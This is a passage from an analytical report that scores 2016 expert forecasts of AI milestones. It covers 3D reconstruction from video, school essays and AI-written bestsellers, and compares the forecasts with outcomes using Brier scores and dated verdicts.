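If a ray passes through a thin curtain with an α of 0.3 and then hits a solid wall with an α of 1, the pixel is 30% curtain colour and 70% wall colour.

To train the network, the software uses the same formula to render pixels from the original camera positions, compares them with the real ones, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. NeRF repeated this 100,000 to 300,000 times for each scene, which took one or two days on a single graphics processor. It trained each scene's network from scratch, so the network contained no information about what other houses look like.

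### What NeRF achieved in 2020

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and r is the typical error of a pixel (the root mean square), the score is

20 × log<sub>10</sub>(1 / r)

On eight real scenes, NeRF's typical error was 4.7% of the brightness range (26.5 dB), compared with 6.2% (24.1 dB) for the best earlier method in the comparison. However, the earlier method did slightly better on a measure designed to reflect how people judge similarity.

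Rendering new views of these scenes was much easier than rendering a new route through a house. Each scene had 20 to 62 phone photographs, all taken facing roughly the same way. Mildenhall and colleagues set aside one photograph in eight for testing, so the test views came from the same small area as the training views. The experiment showed that NeRF could produce convincing views between existing photographs.

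By October 2020, the method also worked well for photographs taken all the way round a small, enclosed scene. It worked less well for an object in a large open setting, a problem that Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020) tried to solve in *NeRF++*.

### Faster models and whole houses

Later versions of NeRF were faster and handled larger spaces. The original produced jagged edges, partly because it sampled single points without accounting for the area each pixel covers. *Zip-NeRF* (Barron, Mildenhall and Verbin, 2023) combined a fast type of radiance field with a correction for this, and cut errors by up to 77% on a test with views at several scales. The project's best-known demonstrations are smooth flights through entire houses, but they used large sets of photographs taken for the purpose rather than a short video.

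*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, August 2023) replaced the neural network with one to five million soft, coloured blobs. Each blob is a 3D Gaussian, densest in the middle and fading towards the edges. It has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. The software starts with the points it found while locating the cameras, then adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the images. It splits large blobs and copies small ones where the model lacks detail.

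To render a view, the software projects the blobs onto the screen as ellipses, sorts them by distance and blends them from front to back. The blending formula is the same as NeRF's, except that α<sub>i</sub> now comes from a blob's opacity. Rendering is far faster than with NeRF because the software doesn't run a neural network many times for every pixel. The table compares the method with Mip-NeRF 360, the most accurate earlier method, on two indoor scenes.

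| | Mip-NeRF 360 | Gaussian splatting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29.40 dB | 29.41 dB |
| Training time | 48 hours | 36 minutes |
| Frames per second | 0.09 | 137 |

Gaussian splatting was about 1,500 times faster at rendering, with the same accuracy. A later system, *RadSplat* (2024), exceeded 900 frames per second. Speed doesn't matter much for the milestone, since a laboratory could wait days for one video. But the faster rendering made the technique practical for many more people and let researchers test improvements quickly.

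The accuracy figures have the same limitation as NeRF's. Kerbl and colleagues tested on every eighth photograph in each set, so each test view was normally close to views used in training.

### Why a distant path is harder

The original video doesn't show every surface in the scene. If the camera passes only the front of a sofa, a method trained on that scene alone has no information about what the back looks like.

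Even visible surfaces can end up in the wrong place, and the mistake may not show until the camera leaves the original path. *NeRF++* discusses a general form of this problem, in which a model with the wrong shape can still reproduce every training image if its colours change with the viewing direction in just the right way.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such errors grow. Suppose a wall is z metres away but the model puts it at z′ metres. If the camera moves b metres sideways, and its focal length is f pixels, the wall appears in the wrong place by

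f × b × (1/z − 1/z′)

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a wall placed at 4.2 metres instead of 4, the error is about 12 pixels for every metre the camera moves from the original path. That is about one pixel at 10 centimetres, which few people would notice, but 36 pixels at three metres, enough to visibly misalign a door and its frame.

*Nerfbusters* (Warburg, Weber and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that standard tests missed much of this problem because the test views often came from the same camera path as the training views. Warburg and colleagues instead filmed each scene along two paths, building the model from one and testing it on the other, which is very close to what the survey item describes. Away from the training path, casually filmed scenes had distorted surfaces and "floaters", cloudy fragments hanging in mid-air. The team reduced these with a generative model that had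 learned what 3D shapes usually look like, and their method beat the existing ways of cleaning up a scene.

Gaussian splatting still has this difficulty. Kerbl and colleagues show stretched and blotchy patches in views of an indoor scene that overlap little with the training images, and Mip-NeRF 360 has similar faults there. Filming outwards from inside a room, as people do in a house, can also miss so many viewing directions that the colours come out completely wrong. Kerbl and colleagues dealt with this by first fitting one basic colour per blob, then gradually letting the colour vary with direction. Even from far away, the method tended to keep the detail of surfaces that the photographs covered well.

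The problem persisted in 2026, at least for long drives through cities. *WildCity* (2026) compared three methods with the virtual camera placed one, three and five metres to the side of the recorded route, and every method's images got worse as the distance increased. A street is a severe test because the recording vehicle passes each building once and mostly in one direction, whereas a person filming a living room can turn around.

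### Filling in what the camera missed

A generator trained on many scenes can supply parts of a scene that a model of that scene alone lacks. Many video generators from 2025 and 2026 use diffusion, guided by images of the scene and a description of the camera's movement. The generator can copy surfaces that the images show. It fills in the rest with what is typical of its training data, so it completes a half-visible table and might add a window to the unseen part of a blank wall.

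Training can encourage a system to rely on the images it is given. *Thinking with Imagination* (2026) trained an image generator on 544,197 examples from 11,292 scanned scenes. Each example contained two or three input images, an instruction such as "move 2.5 meters to the left", and the real image from the new position. The training set included only examples whose input images already showed most of the new view, so the generator mainly had to work out how visible objects would look from the new position and had to invent little.

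The most ambitious results come from driving footage. *Effective Multi-sensor Conditioning for Street-view Novel-view Synthesis* (2026) describes a model that produced views from above the car, from neighbouring lanes and from further back, none of which were in its training data. In one test, the road still matched the first frame after the camera had turned away for a long time and then turned back. The researchers report that scenes stayed coherent on all these paths, but they support this with selected examples. The system also used LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances directly, whereas the survey item allows only a video.

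Interactive "world models" generate video continuously while a user steers the camera. *SceneMemBench* (2026) tested six of them. On all six of its measures, the models did better on average when the camera returned to a place it had already shown than when it reached a new one. This is expected, because a model has to invent a new place but can draw on earlier frames for one it has already shown.

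Another difficulty for the milestone is that many of these generators produce images without building an explicit 3D model. A laboratory could solve this by fitting Gaussians to the generated frames, but only if the frames are consistent with one another. If a chimney is wider in one frame than in the next, no single 3D model can match both.

*StrideWorld* (2026) tests this kind of consistency. On 36 views of real places, one model initially completed 43.1% of the test routes. After its developers trained it further on computer-rendered indoor clips, it completed 83.3%, so a modest amount of training on artificial scenes greatly improved its results on real ones.

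### Is an invented room the same scene?

Suppose the original video passes a closed door and the new route goes through it. A generator can produce a realistic bedroom, but it will almost certainly not match the real room. No system could do better, because the video contains no information about that room. The survey's designers probably didn't mean to include such a case, so the fair version of the task limits the new route to rooms that the video shows.

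Even then, the system has to invent some details, because the video may never show the back of an armchair or the floor behind a plant. Filling these in seems compatible with "the same scene", as long as the result fits everything the video does show. A human artist reconstructing the house from the same footage would have to do the same. Moving the sofa or adding a window to a wall that the camera recorded would not be acceptable, however realistic it looked.

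The usual accuracy score, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is poorly suited to judging video from a new path. If a patch of wall hidden in the original video is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a system that paints it grey (0.5) always has a squared error of 0.25. A system that picks black or white is right half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. The grey patch scores about 3 dB higher, even though it is certain to be wrong and makes the video look blurred.

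A better test would use the two-path footage that Warburg and colleagues collected, but with human judges. People who know a house could watch a generated walk through it and say whether anything looks artificial, which tests realism, and whether anything is out of place, which tests whether the video shows the same scene.

### Was 2021 too early?

Alexander dated this milestone to 2021, five years before the respondent median. He shortens the item to a 3D model "sufficient to produce a new video from a different angle", leaving out "realistic" and "substantially". NeRF could arguably do that by 2021, at least for small scenes and modest camera movements. However, his list for the 2022 survey contradicts the 2021 date by marking the same item as not yet reached.

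Under the full wording, 2021 looks too early. The NeRF results published in 2020 were for views close to the original ones, and in 2023, casual captures still produced obvious faults when rendered along a second path.

The strict reading requires a public demonstration that starts with a short, ordinary video, builds a 3D model and produces a realistic video along a very different route. None of these experiments combines all of that, so the milestone is not shown under this reading. Warburg and colleagues ran the closest test, but they reported fewer faults rather than realistic results throughout. The street-view system of 2026 handled distant paths better but needed LiDAR.

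August 2023 is the most defensible date for the lenient reading. By then, radiance fields had produced convincing fly-throughs of whole houses, and Gaussian splatting had matched the best earlier accuracy indoors in under an hour. A short video still lacked coverage, but if the person filming looked around each room, most surfaces would appear from several positions. A leading laboratory could have spent a year training a generator to repair the rest, as Warburg and colleagues had already begun to do. Success is therefore likely, though less so for a hurried video filmed mostly straight ahead.

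| Reading | Date | Against the respondent median (May 2026) | Against the aggregate median (January 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Not shown | At least 7 months later | Still open |
| Lenient | August 2023 | About 2 years 9 months earlier | About 4 years 5 months earlier |

If the system must handle any casual video, the milestone might date from the street-view results of June 2026, assuming the LiDAR is replaceable. The respondent median would then be about one month too early, and the aggregate median still about 19 months too late.

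## Can AI write a bestseller?

AI could write a good school essay by early 2023, close to the date researchers predicted in 2016. It is still unclear whether AI can write a bestseller. Readers often prefer AI prose to human prose in blind tests, but those tests use short passages, and nobody appears to have published one that uses whole novels. People have suspected several successful novels of containing AI text, but nobody has established how much of any of them AI wrote.

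### The school essay

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and two people who scored the 2016 forecasts soon afterwards disagreed about whether it could write a history essay that would get high grades. Patrick Levermore, who scored them in February 2023, counted only publicly demonstrated abilities. He reasoned that if a ChatGPT essay had earned a high mark, somebody would have said so by then. He could find only poor marks. A high-school teacher had given two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or less, and a university essay on social policy had passed with 53.

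Alexander dated the milestone to 2023. He had shortened it to writing "an essay for a high school history class", without mentioning grades or plagiarism detectors. He and Levermore soon agreed that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, met the standard. Levermore left his verdict unchanged because he thought Bing had arrived too late for his cut-off.

Better evidence followed in March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 5, the top grade, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history. American high-school students take this exam at the end of a demanding course. People experienced in marking such essays graded the ones GPT-4 wrote. OpenAI did not publish the essay marks separately, but written answers count for 60% of the score, so a 5 would be hard to reach with weak essays. GPT-4 scored only 2 on each of the two English exams, so it may have been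 better suited to the history exam.

Later grading studies found similar results. In 2023 Steffen Herbold's team at the University of Passau asked 111 teachers to rate essays on 90 topics, and the teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above the students'. Many of the students were not native English speakers, which made it easier for ChatGPT to score higher. In 2024 researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to real psychology exams. Markers did not flag 94% of the submissions, and on average they gave GPT-4's answers higher grades than the real students'.

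The plagiarism condition is easy to meet if it covers only copying, because a chatbot normally writes new sentences. Software that recognises machine-written prose is a harder obstacle, but respondents in 2016 probably did not have it in mind.

The lenient date is February 2023, when Bing's chatbot appeared, and the strict date is March 2023. The strict date is slightly generous because no single test covered both the essay grade and the plagiarism check. A stricter criterion, requiring markers who don't suspect AI use, might move the date to the Reading experiment in June 2024. The respondent median of May 2023 would then be about a year too early instead of two months too late.

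### How a book gets on the list

The New York Times ranks books by the number of copies sold in a week. Thousands of bookshops, chains and online retailers report their sales confidentially, and the newspaper weights the reports to estimate national sales, using a formula it does not fully publish. It has separate lists for hardcover fiction, paperback fiction, and combined print and e-book sales, and it can mark a title with a dagger if shops report bulk orders.

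Because the list is weekly, the speed of sales matters more than the total. People in publishing often estimate that a novel needs to sell 5,000 to 10,000 copies in one week, though the number varies with the season and the competition. A novel that sold 500 copies a week for five years would sell 130,000 copies without coming close to making the list. Publishers therefore collect advance orders and concentrate publicity around the release date. A famous author can get on the list before many people have read the book.

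The rules also exclude many of the books that AI is most likely to have written. The newspaper does not count e-books that only one retailer sells. Self-published authors who want their e-books in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, must sell them only through Amazon, so those e-books cannot make the list however well they sell.

Alexander words the item as writing a novel "that becomes an NYT best-seller", which is much harder than writing one good enough for the list. The original wording also accepts a short story, which would avoid the difficulty of writing at length. But the list ranks books, and publishers rarely sell a single short story as a book, so the standard is usable only for novels.

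A bestseller is defined by its sales, so the preferences of people who buy popular novels matter more than those of critics. Many bestsellers have plain prose and familiar plots.

### Which prose do readers prefer?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative blind test. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and asked them to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers received 20 sample passages by the author they were imitating, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what should happen.

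In the first part, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. In the second part, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors by training it further on that author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had a model describe the content of each, and trained GPT-4o to turn the description back into the passage. They excluded from the training data the original passages that the writers and models had to emulate.

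The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers judged the passages, but no writer judged their own work. In each comparison, they read one human and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio compares the odds of choosing it with the odds of choosing the human one:

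odds ratio = (p / (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))<sup>2</sup>

The ratio of 8.16 for experts judging the style of fine-tuned AI therefore means that they chose the AI passage 74% of the time, not 89%. The table converts all the ratios this way.

| AI passage chosen for | By experts | By general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, instructions only | 29% | 51% |
| Writing quality, instructions only | 27% | 57% |
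| Style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |
| Writing quality, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment with a different group of general readers. It reports that experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning, more than the 73% implied by the table. The figures agree if the later paper counts majority verdicts. Three experts judged each pair, and if each independently prefers the human passage 73.5% of the time, a majority will prefer it about 83% of the time.

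General readers are closer to the public that buys bestsellers, and they liked the AI's writing slightly better even without fine-tuning. In a New York Times quiz with more than 86,000 participants, 54% also preferred the AI passages. But the general readers in the experiment agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, so many of their preferences were probably weak.

The experiment is strong evidence that AI can write good prose for a page or two. It is much weaker evidence about storytelling, because the instructions already described what happened in each passage. The human writers were also imitating somebody else, which may not bring out their best work. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage, so the striking results in the second half of the table depend on 30 AI texts.

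Other research suggests that AI stories can be recognised by their plots as well as their prose. *StoryScope* (2026) compares human stories with stories that five AI models wrote from the same 10,272 prompts. It describes each story by 304 narrative features and uses them to train software to tell the two kinds apart. The software scored 93.9 out of 100 even after the stories' style had been edited. The AI stories resembled one another, while the human authors made rarer narrative choices.

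This sameness would count against AI in a literary prize, but it may not matter much for a thriller or a romance, because readers of these genres often want something close to the last book they enjoyed. Readers also didn't seem to object strongly to AI itself in *Know Your Author* (2026), an experiment in which labelling short stories as human or AI made no reliable difference to their ratings. With only about 250 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in ratings for stories labelled as AI.

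### What length adds

A novel has to agree with itself. If a character learns a secret in chapter 3, she cannot be surprised by it in chapter 20, and a gun that someone threw into a river cannot reappear in a drawer. The number of possible contradictions grows much faster than the text, because any fact can conflict with any other. With n facts, there are

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs. A short passage that establishes 10 facts has 45 pairs, while a novel that establishes 2,000 has almost two million. Most of these pairs have nothing to do with each other, but the writer still has to notice the ones that do.

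Besides staying consistent, a novel needs early events that matter hundreds of pages later, characters who change for reasons readers believe, and a style that stays distinctive without becoming repetitive. A simile that works once can irritate readers by its fifteenth appearance, and no test with 450-word passages could reveal that.

In 2025 Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that language models could not yet handle all this automatically over thousands of words, though a person could build a novel from shorter pieces. Most systems for long stories similarly plan the plot, write one section at a time, and carry forward a summary of what has happened. Because a summary leaves things out, it may omit a detail that seemed unimportant in chapter 2 but matters in chapter 30.

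*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) tested a system designed to keep better track of the story. The system used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to generate stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, and 100,000 words is a normal length for a novel. Neither consistency nor writing quality got noticeably worse as the stories became longer. This is probably the best evidence that AI can produce a coherent text of novel length. But Wan and Chen measured both with benchmarks, and a consistent story can still be dull.

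Few researchers have asked people to judge whole books, mainly because reading them takes long. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) notes that existing tests of story evaluation mostly used texts of 100 to 2,000 tokens (at most about 1,500 words). At eight hours a novel, 100 people would need 8,000 hours to read ten novels each, compared with about 50 hours to judge ten pairs of short passages each at three minutes a pair.

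Researchers often use language models to judge AI-written stories. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) used two models to score stories of 20 and 100 pages. People then checked a sample of the models' comments and generally found them reasonable. They did not say whether they would have finished the stories or recommended them to a friend, which would be a closer measure of whether a book could become a bestseller.

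### How well do AI novels sell?

Sales figures can partly replace the missing test, since buyers of a novel usually choose it for themselves. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the AI detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched the novels to their daily Amazon sales.

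Pangram divides a book into short stretches of text and labels each one. A book counted as having substantial AI text if Pangram labelled more than 25% of its stretches as anything other than human-written. These books made up 20% of the sample but only 12% of sales in the period around their release, so they sold worse than average. But their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

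The most successful book in the sample sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000. It averaged about 1,550 copies a week, well short of what the New York Times list usually requires. But sales are seldom even, and if a tenth of those copies had sold in the best week, that week's sales would have been about 8,000. The sample was random, so the full market probably contains bigger successes.

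The figures depend on the detector, which has a reported error rate of 0.04% on human-written text. If those errors were random, about one in nine human-written novels with 300 stretches would have at least one false alarm, but practically none would have the 76 needed to exceed the 25% threshold. Systematic errors are more of a concern. If an author's natural style resembles AI prose, the detector could mistake most of her book for AI writing.

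Even a correct result doesn't show how much of the work was human. A book just over the threshold could be three-quarters human, and the flagged part could include passages that a person wrote and software polished. A person may also have invented the plot, rejected ten bad versions of each chapter and rewritten the ending. The sales show that many people will buy novels containing a lot of AI text, but not that a system can write one that sells as well without human help.

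The best-known author who openly uses AI has relied on quantity. "Coral Hart" reportedly published more than 200 romance novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of roughly 250 per title. Bransford (2026), in *Here come the A.I. slop novels (This week in books)*, doubts some of the sales figures. By November 2026 Hart was claiming 370 novels under 21 pen names, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so its news reports deserve some caution.

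### Novels under suspicion

"Daggermouth", a dystopian romance by H.M. Wolfe, is the most successful novel to face accusations of AI use. Wolfe first self-published it, and NHPR's *Check This Out* (2026) dates the new publisher's edition to 28 July 2026. In August it was No. 1 in hardcover fiction on the Publishers Weekly list, reproduced in WTOP News' *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026). A No. 1 hardcover novel would normally be on the New York Times list too.

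Chakrabarty's team ran the book through the AI detector Pangram, and The Atlantic cited their research in reporting that it had hallmarks of AI use. Wolfe denies the allegation and says generative AI does not belong in the writing process. Her publisher, Simon & Schuster, stands behind her and says detectors produce false positives, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*. Nobody has produced drafts, chat logs or an admission that would settle the question, so the book's success is not evidence that AI wrote a bestseller.

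Other publishers withdrew books suspected of AI use before they could become bestsellers. Mia Ballard's horror novel "Shy Girl" was apparently the first that a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use, according to a New York Times report cited in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. Hachette cancelled the American edition in March 2026. The British edition had sold 1,800 print copies, and Pangram's chief executive estimated that 78% of the text was AI-generated, according to Futurism's *Novel Pulled From Shelves After Author Is Accused of Using AI*. Ballard denies using AI and says someone who edited the book did.

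Jerry Falade's crime novel "Call Me, I'll Hide the Body" is more relevant to quality. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) reports that fourteen publishers bid for the American rights and that he signed a deal for more than $2 million. The deal collapsed in July 2026 because his agents could not verify that he had written the whole book. Falade says he used AI only for research. There is no public proof that AI wrote much of the novel, but if it did, the bidding would show that experienced editors thought such a text could sell very well.

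Thélyson Orélien's novel "C'était ça ou mourir" also dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, in October 2026 because of AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026). His publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the data attached to some files. But Boréal could not establish how he had used AI and said there might never be a definite answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026).

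The human share of a book's text is clearer when authors disclose it. Rie Kudan, who won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024, said that about 5% of her novel came directly from ChatGPT. The novel includes conversations with a chatbot, so the ChatGPT text was a deliberate literary device and shows very little about whether AI can write a novel.

Authors have strong reasons to hide heavier use of AI, since they can lose a contract if they admit it. Fine-tuning also makes AI writing harder to detect. In the 2025 experiment, Pangram recognised 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. An AI-written novel could therefore already have been on the list unnoticed, as with hit songs. Accusations of AI use can also be wrong. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, who was accused of using AI, says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to show that she wrote "Wild Horse Country"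 herself (The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*).

### The dates

Under the strict reading, nobody has shown that AI has reached the bestseller milestone. The clearest proof would be a novel on the New York Times list with records showing that AI wrote it. A large blind test in which readers of popular fiction compared complete AI novels with recent bestsellers would also be strong evidence.

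The lenient reading is harder to decide. AI prose is good enough for most readers, and novels with a lot of AI text sell in the tens of thousands. A leading laboratory could also generate thousands of novels, try them on test readers and keep the best. But there is still no good evidence that people enjoy whole novels planned and written by AI. The books that sold well had an unknown amount of human help with the things that make novels hard to write. The lenient verdict is also "not shown", though someone who gives more weight to the sales could reasonably choose July 2026, when Chakrabarty and colleagues published the figures.

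| Item | Reading | Date | Against the respondent median | Against the aggregate median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essay | Strict | March 2023 | About 2 months earlier | About 2 years 10 months earlier |
| School essay | Lenient | February 2023 | About 3 months earlier | About 2 years 11 months earlier |
| Bestseller | Strict | Not shown | Still open | Still open |
| Bestseller | Lenient | Not shown | Still open | Still open |

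A proven AI bestseller in December 2026 would come more than 19 years before the respondent median of May 2046 and more than 22 years before the aggregate median of May 2049. It would also come before the start of the wide confidence interval around the respondent median.

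## How accurate were the 2016 predictions?

On the six writing and media milestones, the ten-year probabilities from 2016 score no better than giving every milestone a 50% chance. The score is the same under the strict and lenient readings. The dates respondents gave look better, with an average error of about a year on the four milestones that have a lenient date. Two people who scored all 32 milestones in 2023 rated the predictions more favourably, but their results depended heavily on the scoring method.

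### Ten milestones reached, nine expected

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used the median answers of respondents who had named years, because it was too early to score the ten-year probabilities. About 6.5 years had passed since the survey. He subtracted one year because a milestone counted as "feasible" if a laboratory could achieve it with a year of work, so he tested what respondents had expected within 5.5 years. He counted only publicly disclosed achievements.

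By his count, AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated that respondents had expected about 9.

A close total can hide large errors on individual milestones, so he also calculated a Brier score. If p<sub>i</sub> is the stated probability for milestone i, and o<sub>i</sub> is 1 if AI reached it and 0 if not, the score for N milestones is

B = ((p<sub>1</sub> − o<sub>1</sub>)² + (p<sub>2</sub> − o<sub>2</sub>)² + … + (p<sub>N</sub> − o<sub>N</sub>)²) / N

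The survey scored 0.21, where lower is better. Perfect predictions would score 0, assigning 50% to every prediction would score 0.25, and picking probabilities at random between 0% and 100% would score 0.33 on average.

Levermore then changed the dates in the forecasts to see whether they would have scored better. The last column of the table shows the scores from applying his rule to the medians and verdicts he published.

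| Version of the forecasts | Levermore's score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 (one shuffle) | 0.27 (average of all shuffles) |

The recalculation matches his main result but not the others. His own calculation may have treated the altered dates in a way he doesn't describe. The actual forecasts do best in both columns, but the gaps in the second column are so small that one or two different verdicts would close them.

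A single verdict can change the survey's score a lot. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, in the copy posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the score was 0.19 before the scorer reversed his verdicts on two milestones. He had first decided that AI could beat the best StarCraft players but could not explain its moves in computer games. The StarCraft forecast counted as 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met, so the whole change came from the other milestone.

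### Rounding down to 10%

Respondents gave years for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, and 5.5 years usually fell between two of these. Levermore used the highest of the three probabilities that the forecast had reached by then, without estimating a value in between. If the forecast had not yet reached 10%, he still used 10%.

For the school essay, the median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance and 7 years for a 50% chance. A straight line between those points gives 38% at 5.5 years, but the rule counts the forecast as 10%.

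| School essay | Score if reached | Score if not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded down to 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Straight line, 38% | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The rule makes the forecasts look more cautious than they were. It puts 24 of the 32 milestones at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%, which implies that respondents expected 6.8 to be met. Levermore's separate estimate of that number was 9. The rule also distorts the check on whether 10% forecasts came true about 10% of the time. Six of the 24 did (25%), but most of those forecasts were higher than 10%.

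Rounding down worsens the Brier score on milestones that AI reached but improves it on those that AI did not reach. With straight lines for all 32 milestones, the score is 0.22, so the rule does not seem to have hurt the respondents overall, although Levermore thought it penalised them unfairly. He also thought that his shortcuts together had raised the score by roughly 5% to 10%.

### Did respondents know which milestones would come first?

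Levermore's shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the real ones, and he took this as slight evidence that respondents knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled the forecasts only once, and the result was worse than the average shuffle's score of 0.27. About one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts, so there is some evidence that respondents knew, but chance could easily explain the result.

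The survey looks less accurate when compared with a forecast that gives every milestone the same chance. Someone who expected AI to reach about nine of the 32 milestones, but had no idea which, could have given each a 29% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the survey. The respondents were roughly right about how many milestones AI would reach, but their opinions about individual milestones improved the score very little.

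### Six too early and six too late

Alexander scored the same forecasts in June 2023 by comparing the respondents' median forecast for each milestone with the year he thought AI had reached it. He found six forecasts too early and six too late, and concluded that respondents had no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism.

His table contains six milestones that AI reached well before the median date. Eight or nine forecasts were too early, depending on whether translation is counted. AI reached three milestones up to a year after the median date, five more were overdue, and translation, due in 2023, was also still unmet. He may have arrived at his total of six by treating gaps of up to a year as on time and counting translation as late.

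Scoring the forecasts in 2023, partway through the period they covered, makes the respondents look more pessimistic than they may turn out to be. By then, a forecast for 2026 could have proved too late, if AI had already reached the milestone, but it could not yet have proved too early. Fifteen milestones had a median predicted date of 2026, including all six that AI reached well ahead of time. By Alexander's reckoning, AI had not reached the other nine, so they did not count for or against the respondents.

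Alexander also wrote that respondents had been wrong only once when they were 90% sure, about the video game Angry Birds. That was one failure in three, because by June 2023 only two other milestones, winning at poker and grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects, had passed the date by which the median respondent was 90% sure. This failure rate is higher than 90% confidence implies, but three forecasts are too few to show much.

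### How the two scorings treated the six items

Levermore and Alexander agreed on five of the six items. Both judged that AI had reached the new-viewpoint milestone but not the Top 40, artist-imitation, voice-actor or bestseller milestones. They disagreed about the school essay. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter had ChatGPT write an essay on the survey's example question about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark.

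This report's verdicts differ from Levermore's on two milestones. The essay milestone has a lenient date of February 2023, which would raise his Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24. The new-viewpoint milestone has a lenient date of August 2023, so it should not have counted in February, and not counting it would lower the score to 0.19. Both changes together leave the score at 0.21.

Nobody appears to have published a later scoring of the 2016 milestones. Levermore wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he would probably update his scoring in a year, but he does not seem to have done so. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a different survey, which asked people to forecast a single year.

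### The errors in years

The table compares both medians with outcomes as of December 2026. "Too early" means the forecast date came before the milestone did. A forecast is undecided if its date has not arrived and AI has not been shown to reach the milestone.

| Item | Reading | Outcome | Respondent median | Error in years | Aggregate median | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | Strict | Not shown | May 2026 | At least 0.6 too early | October 2027 | Undecided |
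| Top 40 | Lenient | August 2026 | May 2026 | 0.3 too early | October 2027 | 1.2 too late |
| Artist imitation | Both | Not shown | May 2026 | At least 0.6 too early | March 2027 | Undecided |
| Voice actor | Strict | Not shown | May 2026 | At least 0.6 too early | May 2025 | At least 1.6 too early |
| Voice actor | Lenient | August 2025 | May 2026 | 0.8 too late | May 2025 | 0.3 too early |
| New viewpoint | Strict | Not shown | May 2026 | At least 0.6 too early | January 2028 | Undecided |
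| New viewpoint | Lenient | August 2023 | May 2026 | 2.8 too late | January 2028 | 4.4 too late |
| Bestseller | Both | Not shown | May 2046 | Undecided | May 2049 | Undecided |
| School essay | Strict | March 2023 | May 2023 | 0.2 too late | January 2026 | 2.8 too late |
| School essay | Lenient | February 2023 | May 2023 | 0.3 too late | January 2026 | 2.9 too late |

Under the strict reading, the respondents' median dates for five milestones have passed. Four were too early, and the essay date was almost exactly right. The Top 40 entry is still current, since 凤凰网's *杀入Billboard，单曲播放量3500万次，4人团队小众App正凭“免费无限”改写AI音乐？* (2026), an article from 30 November on a Chinese news site, lists "Rubberz" at No. 58. The respondents' errors probably exaggerate their optimism, because the strict reading tends to date milestones late.

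Under the lenient reading, the respondent median was wrong by an average of 1.0 year on the four milestones with a date, and the aggregate median by 2.2 years. The aggregate median did worse because its dates were later, and AI reached three of the four milestones before them. The comparison slightly favours the respondent median because it leaves out artist imitation, where the respondent median has already missed and the aggregate median's date, March 2027, has not yet passed.

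The lenient dates may also make the forecasts look slightly more accurate than they were, because they ignore the year of work that the definition allows. If all four milestones became feasible a full year earlier, every one of those respondent medians was too late, by 1.9 years on average, and the average error of the aggregate medians rises to 3.1 years. The lenient reading therefore suggests that respondents' predictions were somewhat too late, while the strict reading suggests that they were too early.

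### The ten-year probabilities

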